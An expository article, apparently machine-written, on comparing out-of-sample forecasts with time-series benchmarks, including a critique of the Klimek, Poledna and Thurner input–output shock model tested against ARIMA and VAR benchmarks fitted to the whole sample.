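# Comparing out-of-sample forecasts with time-series benchmarks fitted to the whole sample

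## How a forecasting model is compared with a benchmark

Forecast evaluation means checking a method's predictions against what later happened. Economists do it for growth and exchange rates, hydrologists for river flow, and machine-learning researchers for large collections of time series. Usually, a researcher forecasts the same dates with a proposed model (the candidate) and a simple method it has to beat (the benchmark), then compares the errors. Smaller errors for the candidate count as evidence that it captures something useful.

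A comparison with a benchmark can be weaker evidence than it looks. In *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022) write that they regularly come across papers at leading AI conferences, even winners of best-paper awards, with inadequate or misleading benchmarks. Some faults are crude, such as using a non-seasonal benchmark for a seasonal series. In other cases, either the model or the benchmark uses data that the other does not, or data that nobody could have had at the time of the forecast.

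### Measuring the errors

Suppose a country's steel output index for the years 2001 to 2010 was 110, 120, 115, 105, 100, 105, 109, 117, 113 and 115. At the end of 2006, a forecaster forecasts the index for 2007. The forecast origin is 2006, the year in which the forecaster makes the forecast and the last year with a known value. The horizon is the time from the origin to the year being forecast, here one year. A forecast for 2009 from the same origin has a horizon of three years.

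The forecast error is the outcome minus the forecast. The table gives one-year-ahead forecasts for the last four years from a benchmark that repeats the previous year's value and from a hypothetical candidate model.

| Year | Outcome | Benchmark forecast | Error | Candidate forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 109 | 105 | 4 | 108 | 1 |
| 2008 | 117 | 109 | 8 | 112 | 5 |
| 2009 | 113 | 117 | −4 | 116 | −3 |
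| 2010 | 115 | 113 | 2 | 114 | 1 |

The mean squared error (MSE) is the average of the squared errors, and its square root (RMSE) puts the result back into the units of the series:

$$\text{MSE}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i^2, \qquad \text{RMSE}=\sqrt{\text{MSE}}$$

The benchmark has an MSE of (16 + 64 + 16 + 4)/4 = 25 and an RMSE of 5. The candidate has an MSE of 9 and an RMSE of 3, so the ratio of its RMSE to the benchmark's is 0.6. Squaring gives large misses a heavy weight: 2008 accounts for 64 of the benchmark's total squared error of 100 and 25 of the candidate's 36. With so few forecasts, a significance test is needed to judge whether the gap is more than luck.

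### The benchmark models

The benchmark in the table is the random walk, also known as the naive or no-change forecast. For any horizon $h$ it predicts the last observed value:

$$\hat y_{t+h}=y_t$$

The naive forecast repeats the last observed value. If a series moves by adding an unpredictable step of average zero to its last value, no method can beat this forecast in the long run, and Hewamalage and colleagues point out that any apparent superiority is then pure chance. They name stock prices and wind speed among the series that come close to this behaviour.

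A first-order autoregression, or AR(1), predicts a series from its own previous value:

$$y_{t+1}=c+\phi y_t+\varepsilon_{t+1}$$

The parameters are $c$ and $\phi$, and $\varepsilon$ is the unpredictable part. To fit the model, the forecaster chooses the $c$ and $\phi$ that minimize the sum of squared errors over past pairs of years. For the steel data up to 2006, this gives $c=54$ and $\phi=0.5$, so the forecast for 2007 is 54 + 0.5 × 105 = 106.5. Each later year's forecast moves half the remaining distance to a long-run level of 108. An AR(*p*) model uses the last *p* values instead of only the last one.

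ARIMA(*p,d,q*) models widen the family. The forecaster first takes year-to-year changes of the series *d* times, calls the result $w_t$, and then predicts it from its own last *p* values and from the last *q* errors:

$$w_t=c+\phi_1 w_{t-1}+\dots+\phi_p w_{t-p}+\varepsilon_t+\theta_1\varepsilon_{t-1}+\dots+\theta_q\varepsilon_{t-q}$$

The random walk is ARIMA(0,1,0) with $c=0$, and the AR(1) is ARIMA(1,0,0). A vector autoregression (VAR) does the same job for several series at once:

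$$\mathbf{y}_t=\mathbf{c}+A_1\mathbf{y}_{t-1}+\dots+A_p\mathbf{y}_{t-p}+\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}_t$$

If $\mathbf{y}$ holds steel output and car output, the matrices $A$ allow this year's steel forecast to depend on last year's car output. Even with two series and one lag, the model has six coefficients to estimate, compared with two for the AR(1).

None of these equations explains why steel output moves, whereas the equations of a structural model describe how the system works, for instance how much steel goes into a car. A shock-based model is a structural model that forecasts by tracing a disturbance through those equations. If car makers buy a fifth of the country's steel, a 10 per cent cut in car production reduces steel orders by about 2 per cent, before any further effects on ore and energy. Such a model can use information that is not in the past data on steel output, and it can forecast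 the effects of an event with no precedent in the data. But the researcher has to set many more numbers, and often has to supply the size of the disturbance from outside the model.

### Why a benchmark is needed

An RMSE of 3 index points is neither good nor bad on its own. Zarnowitz (1967), in *Yardsticks of Predictive Performance*, showed how misleading raw errors can be, using forecasts of the American economy from the 1950s and early 1960s. One set of forecasts had an RMSE of 6.05 percentage points for the yearly change in spending on producers' durable equipment, and 1.56 for the change in consumer spending on nondurable goods. The equipment forecasts were still the better of the two when compared with a simple benchmark, a projection of the average past change. Their error was about 40 per cent smaller than the benchmark's. Consumer spending on nondurables grew so steadily that the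 benchmark's error was less than half the forecasters'.

Zarnowitz used four mechanical rules as benchmarks: no change, a repeat of the last change, the average past change, and an autoregression. The choice of rule can determine whether forecasts beat the benchmark. For gross national product in 1953–63, one group's forecasts had an RMSE about a third lower than that of the no-change rule but about 9 per cent higher than that of the average-change rule. The no-change rule is easy to beat when a series is growing, because it misses the growth every year. Zarnowitz therefore treated the simplest rules as "minimal standards", which can screen out poor forecasts but cannot prove that the remaining ones are good.

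Builders of large economic models faced the same demand. Cooper (1972), in *The Predictive Performance of Quarterly Econometric Models of the United States*, wrote that a model "must forecast more accurately than a purely mechanical scheme" with no economic content. Cooper recounts that when the economist Carl Christ tested two early versions of the Klein–Goldberger model of the American economy, the results favoured the naive rules, although a later version beat them in another economist's test. According to the online textbook chapter *Low-hanging fruit*, Morlidge found in 2014 that half of the forecasts across several businesses also failed to improve on a forecast of no change.

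### Four settings for a test

A prediction is **in-sample** when the forecaster used the outcome for that date to fit the model. If the forecaster fits the AR(1) to all ten years of steel data, the parameters become about 59.5 and 0.467, and the prediction for 2007 rises from 106.5 to 108.5, closer to the outcome of 109. The prediction improves because the parameters already reflect 2007 and the three years after it. The University of New Mexico course notes *Evaluating forecast accuracy* warn that such fitted values are often not true forecasts, and give the average-change rule as an example. Over the whole steel series, that rule adds (115 − 110)/9, or about 0.56, each year, so its "forecast" for 2002 depends on the value for 2010.

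To test a forecasting model on past data, a researcher cuts the series at some date, fits the model only to the data before it, forecasts what came after, and scores the result. These are out-of-sample forecasts, though economists often call them "pseudo-out-of-sample" because the researcher already has the later data. At longer horizons, a single cut can let later data into the training set. Suppose a model predicts steel output three years ahead directly, and its first test forecast starts from 2006. The example that pairs 2005 with its outcome in 2008 would stay in the training set, even though nobody had that outcome in 2006. To prevent this, *4Cast Lab* (2026), which describes an open-source forecasting application, removes the last $h-1$ training rows for forecasts $h$ periods ahead, so two rows in this example.

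Diebold (2012), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, argues against using re-enactment to choose between models, as opposed to comparing two sets of forecasts. He argues that researchers do better to fit every model to all the data and then penalise each for its number of parameters. The Akaike criterion, a standard penalty, multiplies the in-sample MSE by $e^{2k/T}$ for $k$ parameters and $T$ observations. For an AR(1) fitted to nine pairs of years, that adds 56 per cent. Diebold still considers re-enactment useful for learning how methods performed in particular episodes, such as recessions. His proposal treats both models alike, so it does not justify fitting one to the full sample and the other to part of it.

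Statistical offices revise their figures, so a forecast tested on today's data may draw on numbers that weren't available when it would have been made. Suppose that steel output for 2006 was first published as 103 and raised to 105 two years later, and that output for 2007 was 109. A random-walk forecaster in early 2007 would have predicted 103 and missed by 6, but the same test on today's data shows a miss of 4. Stark and Croushore (2002), in *Forecasting with a Real-time Data Set for Macroeconomists*, found that error measures can look deceptively low on the latest data for this reason. To avoid the problem, researchers can rebuild the data set as it stood at each forecast's origin, the date when the forecast would have been made. In *Time-Series Foundation Models That Understand Data Revisions*, Ahmed (2026) labels each figure with the period it describes and the dates between which it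 was current, and a forecast may use only figures released by its origin. The researcher also has to choose in advance which published value counts as the outcome. Ahmed scores forecasts against both the first published value and the value in force 180 days later. This approach is unnecessary for exchange rates and share prices, which aren't revised, but Diebold calls it tremendously relevant for most macroeconomic series and says that researchers rarely use it.

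When a forecast is issued before the outcome, no later data exist to leak into it. Zarnowitz collected forecasts of this kind, typically issued late in the preceding year. *TS-Arena* (2025) presents a platform on which researchers register forecasts from current models before the values arrive. The wait for those values is months, according to *fev-bench* (2025), a collection of forecasting tasks for pretrained models. For an annual series like the steel index, four forecasts would take four years. Because of this delay, most of the evidence on forecasting models comes from re-enacting forecasts on past data.

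### Fixed, recursive and rolling fitting

A researcher who re-enacts forecasts from several origins needs a rule for when to refit the model. Under a fixed scheme, the researcher estimates the parameters once and keeps them. Under a recursive scheme, which machine-learning researchers call an expanding window, the researcher refits at every origin on all the data up to that date. Under a rolling scheme, the researcher also refits at every origin, but on a window of constant length, so the oldest year drops out as a new one comes in.

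The three schemes give different 2008 steel forecasts from 2007, even with the same AR(1). Fixed parameters from 2001–2006 give 108.5, recursive fitting on 2001–2007 gives 108.9, and a rolling six-year window, 2002–2007, gives 106.8. The rolling forecast is lower because its window no longer contains the jump from 110 to 120 at the start of the series. Dropping old data helps after a structural break, a lasting change in how the series behaves. With a short series, it discards information the forecaster needs, and Hewamalage and colleagues recommend the expanding window (recursive fitting) in that case.

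A model can receive new data without being refitted. All three forecasts above start from the 2007 value of 109, including the one with fixed parameters. A researcher could instead forecast all four years from 2006. The random walk would then predict 105 every time, and its RMSE over the same four years would be 9 instead of 5. A candidate model that received a new observation every year would look much better against this benchmark, even though its own forecasts had not changed.

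### What to ask about each side

Comparing a candidate model with a benchmark requires knowing, for each, which data were used to estimate the parameters, which data were used to make the forecast, and who chose the model and what they had seen beforehand. The data used for estimation and the data used for forecasting can differ within the same method, as these ways of forecasting steel output for 2008 show.

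| Method | Data that set the parameters | Data that entered the 2008 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk | None | 2007 output |
| Recursive AR(1) | 2001–2007 | 2007 output |
| Full-sample AR(1) | 2001–2010 | 2007 output |
| Structural model with actual car exports | 2001–2007 | 2007 output and 2008 car exports |

The third row is a full-sample benchmark. Its parameters are estimated from the whole series, including the years under test, which usually gives it an advantage over an otherwise identical recursive benchmark. The fourth row's parameters are estimated without data from the years under test, but its forecast for 2008 uses that year's export figure, which a forecaster in 2007 could not have had. Economists call this an ex post forecast. In an ex ante forecast, the forecaster has to predict exports too. Cooper used ex post forecasts to keep human judgment out of the comparison,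 but noted that a model that takes net exports as given has an obvious advantage in predicting national product over one that has to explain them.

Later data can also enter the training set when a researcher prepares the series. A three-year moving average centred on 2006 includes the value for 2007, so smoothing the whole series before splitting it mixes data from the test years into the training years. Small differences in timing also affect the comparison. Zarnowitz first based his no-change rule for industrial production on data no later than the third quarter, although forecasters writing at the end of the year usually had the October figure and sometimes November's. When he moved the rule's starting point to November, the ratios of forecast error to benchmark error rose by as much as half, to between 0.65 and 0.80, so the forecasters were still more accurate than the rule, but by much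 less.

The choice of model is the hardest part to check, because the equations don't show how it was made. Cooper cites Milton Friedman's argument that a good fit over a given period reflects the investigator's persistence as well as the model's merit. Out-of-sample tests do not remove the problem, and Diebold observes that they also let the investigator search over the date at which to split the series. *Can we create a `race to the top' for weather forecasts* (2026), which proposes standards for forecasts aimed at small farmers, asks developers to disclose how they separated the test data from the training data and any model selection or fine-tuning they did on the test data.

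Suppose a researcher tries all 27 ARIMA models for steel with *p*, *d* and *q* between 0 and 2. The researcher refits each one recursively, so that no parameter reflects a later year, and reports the one with the lowest RMSE for 2007–2010. The researcher has still used the outcomes of those four years to choose the model. This makes the model look more accurate than it is, which favors it if it is the candidate and makes it harder to beat if it is the benchmark.

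## An input–output shock model against ARIMA models fitted to every year

Klimek, Poledna and Thurner (2019), in *Quantifying economic resilience from input–output susceptibility to improve predictions of economic growth*, built a shock-based model of national economies and compared its forecasts with those of ARIMA models. They fitted the ARIMA models only to data from before the forecast year in one comparison, and to the full sample, every year from 2000 to 2014, in another. They report that their model outperformed the ARIMA models in both.

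The data come from the World Input–Output Database, a set of yearly tables showing what industries buy from each other. The paper uses 56 sectors in 43 countries, which gives 2,408 output series with only 15 values each. It presents its model, which comes from statistical physics, as a way to describe economies out of equilibrium, but the model's equations reduce to an autoregression.

### From an input–output table to a forecast

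An input–output table shows how much each sector sells to every other sector and to final customers, such as households and governments. Dividing sector *i*'s sales to sector *j* by *j*'s total output gives the technical coefficient $A_{ij}$, the amount of *i*'s product that *j* needs for one unit of output. If car makers buy 20 million dollars of steel to make 100 million dollars of cars, the coefficient is 0.2. *Reconstruction of Demand Shocks in Input-Output Networks* (2020) explains that the coefficients for one buying sector add up to less than 1 because a unit of output takes less than a unit of purchased inputs.

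Total output $Y$ has to cover what industries need from each other, $AY$, and what final customers want, $D$. This fixes the equilibrium level of output:

$$Y=AY+D \quad\Rightarrow\quad Y^0=(I-A)^{-1}D$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, and economists call $(I-A)^{-1}$ the Leontief inverse. It adds up successive rounds of orders. An extra car needs steel, the steel needs ore and electricity, and so on. *Economic Networks* (2022) writes this sum as $I+A+A^2+\dots$. In an economy with a single sector and $A=0.5$, one extra unit of demand eventually raises output by 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, or 2 units.

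Klimek and colleagues let output adjust gradually. Producers expand when demand exceeds output and cut back when it falls short:

$$\frac{dY}{dt}=(A-I)Y+D+X(t)+F(t)$$

$X(t)$ is a shock to demand and $F(t)$ is random noise that averages zero. In the one-sector economy, 61 per cent of any gap between output and its equilibrium remains after one year and 5 per cent after six. The equation has no separate parameter for the speed of adjustment, so the speed depends only on $A$ and the choice of a year as the time unit. When the authors simulated a shock to the American economy of 2014, sectors took up to six to ten years to recover. They derived that figure from the model and did not estimate it from actual recoveries.

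To calculate the response to a shock, they used linear response theory, which physicists use to work out how a material reacts to a push from the way its small random fluctuations die away. The authors compare this to a house of cards on a tray: the cards that move at a slight nudge are probably the ones that will fall first at a harder push. For the economy, they simulated the equation with noise but no shock and measured how each sector's output varied with every other sector's output some time earlier. Adding up these relationships over all time lags $\tau$ gives the susceptibility matrix:

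$$\rho_{ki}=\int_0^\infty \sum_j \langle Y_k(\tau)\,Y_j(0)\rangle_0\,(\sigma^{-1})_{ji}\,d\tau$$

The angle brackets denote averages in the absence of a shock, and output is measured as a deviation from its equilibrium. The covariance of the sectors' outputs at the same moment is $\sigma$. $\rho_{ki}$ is the eventual change in sector *k*'s output after a permanent one-unit rise in demand for sector *i*. Stopping the integral at $T$ years gives $\rho(T)$, the response after $T$ years.

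A forecast also needs the size of the shock, which the data do not show. The authors therefore infer it. They assume that the whole change in output from year $t$ to year $t+1$ came from a lasting shift in demand at the start of that period, and they calculate the shift that would have produced it:

$$\tilde X=\rho(1)^{-1}\,[Y(t+1)-Y(t)]$$

They call this the implied shock. To forecast output in year $t+2$, they let the same shock run for a second year:

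$$\hat Y(t+2)=Y(t)+\rho(2)\,\tilde X$$

The forecast uses the input–output table for year $t$ and output in years $t$ and $t+1$. It uses nothing from year $t+2$, so it is out-of-sample. It isn't a real-time forecast, because all the tables come from a database released in 2016, and nobody had the table for 2008 when 2009 ended.

The paper describes its work as the first linear response theory for input–output economics. Ten years earlier, *Fluctuation-Dissipation Theory of Input-Output Interindustrial Correlations* (2009) had applied the same physics to relations between Japanese industries. It also proposed working backwards from observed changes to detect outside disturbances, which is the idea behind the implied shock.

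### The forecast is a multiple of the last change

In a linear equation like this one, linear response theory is not necessary, because the response has an exact solution. After $\tau$ years, a disturbance has on average shrunk and spread between sectors according to the matrix $e^{(A-I)\tau}$. The covariance between outputs $\tau$ years apart is the same matrix multiplied by $\sigma$. Ferreira, Metz and Barucca (2024), in *Random matrix ensemble for the covariance matrix of Ornstein-Uhlenbeck processes*, give both results for systems that satisfy a symmetry condition called reversibility. Input–output tables generally don't satisfy it, but *Characterising the nonequilibrium stationary states of Ornstein-Uhlenbeck processes* (2018) derives the covariance result without it. The $\sigma$ in the covariance therefore cancels the $\sigma^{-1}$ in the susceptibility formula:

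$$\rho(T)=\int_0^T e^{(A-I)\tau}d\tau=(I-A)^{-1}\left(I-E^T\right), \qquad E=e^{A-I}$$

$E^T$ here means $E$ raised to the power $T$. Write $\Delta Y$ for the last observed change, $Y(t+1)-Y(t)$. Putting the implied shock into the forecast gives

$$\hat Y(t+2)-Y(t)=\rho(2)\rho(1)^{-1}\Delta Y=(I-E^2)(I-E)^{-1}\Delta Y=(I+E)\Delta Y$$

The change from $t$ to $t+1$ has already happened. Subtracting it leaves the forecast for the coming year:

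$$\hat Y(t+2)-Y(t+1)=E\,\Delta Y$$

The input–output model forecasts the next change by multiplying the last change by a fixed matrix. It is therefore a first-order vector autoregression in changes, without a constant, whose coefficients come from the input–output table instead of from past output.

The one-sector economy with $A=0.5$ shows the steps. Suppose output has just fallen by 10.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
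|---|---|---|
| One-year response to a unit shock, ρ(1) | 2 × (1 − 0.607) | 0.787 |
| Implied shock | −10 / 0.787 | −12.7 |
| Two-year response to a unit shock, ρ(2) | 2 × (1 − 0.368) | 1.264 |
| Change after two years | 1.264 × −12.7 | −16.1 |
| Forecast change in the second year | −16.1 + 10 | −6.1 |

The shortcut gives the same answer because $e^{-0.5}$ is 0.607, and 0.607 × −10 is −6.1. An ARIMA(1,1,0) with no constant and $\phi=0.607$ would make identical forecasts in every year.

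With several sectors, the table adds information that single-series models don't use. The matrix $E$ equals $0.37\,(I+A+A^2/2+\dots)$, so a sector's forecast starts from 37 per cent of its own last change and adds contributions from its customers' last changes. Suppose each unit of car output needs 0.2 units of steel, there are no other links, and car output fell by 10 last year while steel output stayed the same. The candidate forecasts a further fall of 3.7 in cars and a fall of 0.7 in steel. An autoregression fitted to steel alone would not use the fall in car output to forecast steel.

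The published matrices do not fully match this derivation from the equations. If no technical coefficient is negative, no entry of $\rho(T)$ or $E$ can be negative. Yet the article reports a substantial number of negative entries in its matrices, which were computed by simulation. In the simulated American shock, construction output rises above its equilibrium level for an extended period after the initial fall, which the exact solution rules out for non-negative coefficients. Simulation error, unusual coefficients in some tables, or a mistake in the code could explain this. The code is available only on request, so the cause cannot be determined from the article alone.

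### The two ARIMA tests

The study's first empirical check, which did not involve ARIMA models, used susceptibilities and outputs from 2000 to predict each sector's average yearly change in output up to 2014. The predictions had a correlation of 0.83 with the outcomes, compared with 0.56 for a sector's initial size alone. The study interprets this as evidence that susceptibility predicts how strongly output fluctuates. However, rises and falls cancel in its formula, so the average depends only on output in the first and last years and measures growth over the whole period.

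In the forecasting tests, a model's score for each country and year is the correlation across sectors between the changes it forecast and the changes that occurred. The predictability gain is the candidate's correlation minus the benchmark's. A correlation does not depend on the scale of the forecasts, so doubling every forecast change would leave the score the same. A *t* test was then used to check whether the average gain differed from zero.

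The main benchmark was an ARIMA(1,1,1), fitted separately to each sector. In the recursive version, the authors fitted it to data up to year $t+1$ and scored forecasts for 2005 to 2014. They rejected the hypothesis that the average gain was zero, with a *p*-value below $10^{-46}$. Some gains reached 100 per cent, which means the correlations differed by 1. They report that the shock model did significantly better in almost every year and country.

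In the full-sample version, they fitted the ARIMA parameters to all the data from 2000 to 2014 and scored predictions for 2003 to 2014. They wrote that this should "clearly stack the deck" against their own model. The *p*-value rose to just below $10^{-12}$. The full-sample test covered 516 country-years, compared with 430 in the recursive test, so a smaller sample can't explain the weaker result. The extra data seems to have helped the ARIMA models, but not enough to outperform the input–output model.

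Results for the crisis years differed between the tests. In the full-sample test, neither model was clearly better for 2009, and the authors suggest this was because the ARIMA models had been fitted to data from the years after the crash. The candidate's largest gain was for 2010 in both tests. The authors conclude that their method is especially good at describing slow recoveries.

The supplement to the preprint, *Economic resilience from input—output susceptibility improves predictions of economic growth and recovery* (2019), reports each model's correlations separately. The candidate's correlations were close to 1 for almost all countries and years except 2009. The recursive ARIMA's correlations were also close to 1 until 2008, but in later years their average fluctuated around zero. The large gains after the crisis therefore came mainly from the benchmark's forecasts getting much worse,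 while the candidate performed about as well as it had before. The candidate also failed to predict the crash, because its forecast for 2009 carried forward the changes of 2008.

A shortage of data could explain much of the ARIMA's collapse. For the 2005 forecast, the recursive ARIMA had five yearly outputs per sector, and so four changes from which to estimate two coefficients and the size of the noise. By 2010 it had nine changes, including the crash, and a single extreme value among nine can move the estimates a long way. The candidate avoids this problem because it estimates nothing from past changes. According to the supplement, the series are too short to estimate higher-order ARIMA models reliably. The same difficulty affects a first-order model.

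The paper repeats the comparison with ARIMA(1,1,0), ARIMA(0,1,1) and ARIMA(1,0,1) models and reports qualitatively the same results, with even larger advantages for the candidate in many cases. The ARIMA(1,1,0) is the most informative of these models because the one-sector candidate has exactly that form. A loss to the candidate could mean that the ARIMA(1,1,0) lacked the links between sectors, or that four to thirteen changes were too few to estimate $\phi$. The comparison does not separate the two explanations.

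### A VAR fitted to the candidate's own equation

Klimek and colleagues also wanted a benchmark that included links between sectors. A vector autoregression (VAR) for 56 sectors has a matrix of 3,136 coefficients, which 15 yearly observations cannot determine. They therefore simulated 10,000 observations from their own equation, without a shock, using each country's input–output table for 2000, and fitted the VAR to these data on a supercomputer. The input–output model outperformed this VAR with a *p*-value below $10^{-117}$, the smallest in the study.

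This VAR has learned nothing from actual changes in output. If the simulated observations are a year apart, its coefficient matrix is $E$ again, apart from sampling error. The difference is that the VAR applies $E$ to the level of output:

$$\hat Y(t+2)=Y^0+E\,[Y(t+1)-Y^0]$$

The equilibrium $Y^0$ comes from the table for 2000. Because the table balances, $Y^0$ equals output in 2000. The VAR therefore forecasts every year that output will move back towards its 2000 level. Suppose that output in the one-sector economy was 100 in 2000, 150 in 2006 and 160 in 2007. The VAR's forecast for 2008 is 136, and the candidate's is 166.

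The reported gains fit this explanation. In most years they were between 1 and 2. The candidate's correlation cannot exceed 1, so a gain above 1 means that the VAR's correlation with the outcomes was negative. The VAR tended to forecast the steepest falls for the sectors that grew most. Its disadvantage was smallest in 2009 and 2010, when the crisis reduced output in many sectors and forecasts of decline were less inaccurate. According to the supplement, the VAR has no linear trend.

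For Germany, the paper also evaluates the VAR for several later years, including 2008, and again finds gains mostly between one and two. A newer table does not remove the problem, because a VAR that uses the table for year $t$ treats output in that year as the equilibrium and so forecasts that part of the last change will reverse. After a fall of 10, the one-sector version forecasts a rise of 3.9, whereas the candidate forecasts a further fall of 6.1. Both forecasts come from the same equation and table, but they differ because the candidate treats the fall as a lasting shift in demand and the VAR treats it as temporary noise. The comparison shows that changes in output tended to persist, but it provides little evidence about whether the input–output table improves a forecast.

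### Drift and repeating the last change

When an ARIMA model forecasts changes, its constant is a drift, which represents the sector's typical yearly growth. Sectors grow at different rates, so a drift helps a model predict which of them will grow most, and this raises its correlation across sectors. Neither the article nor its supplement states whether the ARIMA benchmarks included a drift. The supplement's general introduction to ARIMA models says only that autoregression predicts from past values, "maybe plus a constant term". The simulated VAR had intercepts, but they pulled output towards its level in 2000 and did not represent growth. None of the benchmarks was a plain average of past changes.

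The comparison also lacks a benchmark that repeats the last change, which was one of Zarnowitz's four mechanical rules. In ARIMA notation this is the (0,2,0) model without a constant, and it has no coefficients to estimate. It is also the simple benchmark most similar to the candidate, which multiplies the last change by $E$. The score is a correlation, which does not depend on scale, so repeating all of every sector's last change earns the same score as repeating 60 per cent of it. If all sectors had the same coefficient for their own inputs and bought nothing from each other, the candidate's score would equal this benchmark's in every country and year.

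The gap between the two scores would thus measure what the table contributes. Without that comparison, the study cannot show whether the model did better because the links between industries help predict next year's output or because output changes persist. If they persist, a rule with fixed coefficients will beat an ARIMA(1,1,1) estimated from a handful of observations, whatever the table contains, and no theory of how shocks spread is needed to explain the result.

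Whether a random walk could have served as a benchmark depends on the year from which changes are measured, which the paper does not specify. If changes are measured from $t+1$, the random walk forecasts zero for every sector, so its correlation with the actual changes cannot be calculated. If they are measured from $t$, the forecast change includes the known change from $t$ to $t+1$. The random walk would then score the same as repeating the last change, and high correlations would be much less impressive.

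### The referee's question about the Leontief inverse

Nature Communications published the referees' reports and the authors' replies with the article. One referee asked how the response to a lasting shock could differ from the ordinary Leontief result. The referee wrote that if demand rises by $X$ and stays there, output should change by $(I-A)^{-1}X$ and settle where production again matches demand.

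The authors replied that many entries of their susceptibility matrix were negative, so it had to differ from the Leontief inverse, whose entries cannot be negative because it is a sum of powers of $A$. They considered this difference important for their forecast of the 2018 American tariffs on steel and aluminium. With the Leontief inverse, a fall in demand for metals could only reduce output elsewhere or leave it unchanged, whereas their method also predicted gains in some sectors.

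The referee did not accept the argument, because the sum converges only under certain conditions. In the referee's example, each of two sectors needs two units of the other's product per unit of output, so the sum diverges and every entry of the inverse is negative. The referee had also computed the inverse from the German table for 2014 and found both positive and negative entries. A fall in demand for basic metals produced a large rise in mining, consistent with the paper's tariff results. The referee asked whether the two matrices were fundamentally different and, if so, which gave better forecasts.

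In their second reply, the authors conceded the point about convergence but maintained that the matrices differed, because linear response theory averages over the economy's undisturbed state and the Leontief calculation averages over the new equilibrium. They also supplied the comparison the referee had requested, in which their model beat the Leontief inverse with a *p*-value below $10^{-90}$. They had left this comparison out of earlier drafts because the implied shock is defined only within their method, and they kept it separate from the ARIMA and VAR comparisons for the same reason. The referee found the explanation clear and recommended publication.

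The referee's original objection was correct, given the equation in the article. Letting $T$ grow without limit in the exact solution makes $E^T$ vanish, provided the economy has a stable equilibrium, which the method assumes:

$$\rho=\int_0^\infty e^{(A-I)\tau}d\tau=(I-A)^{-1}$$

The long-run susceptibility matrix is the Leontief inverse. The choice of averages makes no difference because the equation is linear, so the noise averages out and leaves the same path for expected output. The referee had also asked whether simulating the equation again with the implied shock would improve the forecasts. The authors replied that this went beyond the paper. For this equation, the simulation would give the same average forecast as their formula.

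The extra comparison therefore set a two-year response against a long-run one. In the one-sector example, the implied shock of −12.7 lowers output by 16.1 after two years and by 25.4 in the long run. Using the long-run figure as a forecast for year $t+2$ assumes that the economy adjusts fully in two years. A common scale factor would not affect the correlation, but the long-run response also gives more weight to indirect links, which take longer to work through. Even so, the exact equations would usually give the two forecasts similar patterns across sectors, so they do not readily explain such a decisive result. Like the negative entries, this result suggests that the simulated matrices differ from the exact solution.

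The tariff forecast depends on those negative entries. It assumes that American demand for European basic metals disappears completely, and it shows small indirect gains in almost every country, including in German car production. The paper calls these gains consistent with cheaper metal for manufacturers, but it also lists the absence of prices as a limitation of the model. A fall in the price of steel cannot raise car output in a model without prices. With non-negative coefficients and a stable equilibrium, the exact equation produces no gains from a fall in demand.

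### Later work

The press article *Shocking economics* (2019) states that its authors' method clearly outperformed all standard econometric forecasting methods, but the published evidence covers only four ARIMA orders and the simulated VAR. Their institute, the Complexity Science Hub in Vienna, announced that the team would test the tariff forecast once statistics for 2018 and 2019 were available. This would have tested a forecast issued before the outcomes were known, but no such test appears to have been published.

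There also appears to be no independent replication of the ARIMA comparison. *An Agent-Based Extension to Sector-Wise Input-Output Recovery Models* (2025) cites the study. Thurner, one of the study's original authors, later worked on how much information a sector table loses by treating all the firms in an industry as one, a question that directly affects the candidate. In *Estimating the loss of economic predictability from aggregating firm-level production networks*, Diem, Borsos, Reisch and colleagues (2023) compared simulated production losses in a network of 243,399 Hungarian firms with losses in the same network aggregated to industries. They concluded that reasonable predictions need the firm-level data. They compared two versions of a model, so their results do not show how either would perform against an autoregression.

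*In and out of lockdown* (2021), which presents a later input–output model of the British economy during the pandemic, reports accuracy more informatively. It gives a correlation of 0.75 between predicted and actual falls in output across industries, weighted by industry size, and an average absolute error of about 12 percentage points, compared with 14 for the team's initial forecast. Together, these figures show that the model ordered the industries fairly well but still missed the typical industry's output by a wide margin.

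## Why fitting the benchmark to all the data usually makes the test stricter

For the steel index, an AR(1) refitted each year on the data available at the time has an RMSE of 4.5 over 2007–2010, compared with 3.7 for an AR(1) fitted once to all ten years. Both use the same equation and start each forecast from the same last value, so the difference comes entirely from the parameters. A candidate model with an RMSE of 4 would beat the refitted benchmark but lose to the full-sample one.

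Klimek and colleagues relied on this effect when they fitted ARIMA models to all the data from 2000 to 2014. The size of the effect depends mainly on the number of parameters and the length of the series.

### How much fitting lowers the error

The simplest case is a benchmark that predicts every change in a series with the average of *T* observed changes. Suppose each change equals a constant plus independent noise with variance $s^2$. Averaging cancels some of the noise, so the average estimates the constant with an error of variance $s^2/T$. The noise in a new change, which is not included in the average, is independent of that error. The expected squared error of its forecast is therefore the sum of the two variances, $s^2(1+1/T)$.

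A change that did enter the average has pulled the average towards itself, because its own noise makes up part of the average's error. This overlap lowers the expected squared error by $2s^2/T$, which leaves $s^2(1-1/T)$. For a linear model with *k* parameters fitted by least squares, the same reasoning gives

$$\text{in-sample MSE}=s^2\left(1-\frac{k}{T}\right), \qquad \text{MSE on new data}\approx s^2\left(1+\frac{k}{T}\right)$$

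Rosset and Tibshirani (2017), in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression*, call the gap of $2ks^2/T$ by its standard name, "optimism". Both formulas assume that the model is correct, and the formula for new data also assumes that the predictors take the same values as in the fitted data.

Fifteen yearly observations give 14 changes. A full-sample benchmark with two parameters fitted to all 14 has an expected in-sample MSE of $0.86s^2$. A recursive benchmark fitted to the first ten changes has an expected MSE of about $1.2s^2$ on the eleventh. A candidate with an MSE of $1.1s^2$ would beat the recursive benchmark and lose to the full-sample one.

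Most of the gap arises because the researcher scores the benchmark on the same outcomes that set its parameters. The four extra changes account for only a sixth of the gap, since a benchmark fitted to 14 changes would still have an MSE of about $1.14s^2$ on new data. Even a forecaster who knew the true parameters would have an expected MSE of $s^2$, which is higher than the full-sample benchmark's. With 1,000 observations, the two formulas give $0.998s^2$ and $1.002s^2$, so the choice of benchmark hardly matters.

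For short autoregressions, the formula for new data is rough and usually understates the forecast error, because the next forecast starts from a new predictor value that may lie outside the range of the old ones. For normally distributed predictors, Rosset and Tibshirani's results give an expected MSE of $s^2(1+k/(T-k-1))$. The table compares the two formulas for two parameters.

| Changes available for fitting | Same predictor values | New, normally distributed values |
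|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.50s² | 3.00s² |
| 10 | 1.20s² | 1.29s² |
| 13 | 1.15s² | 1.20s² |

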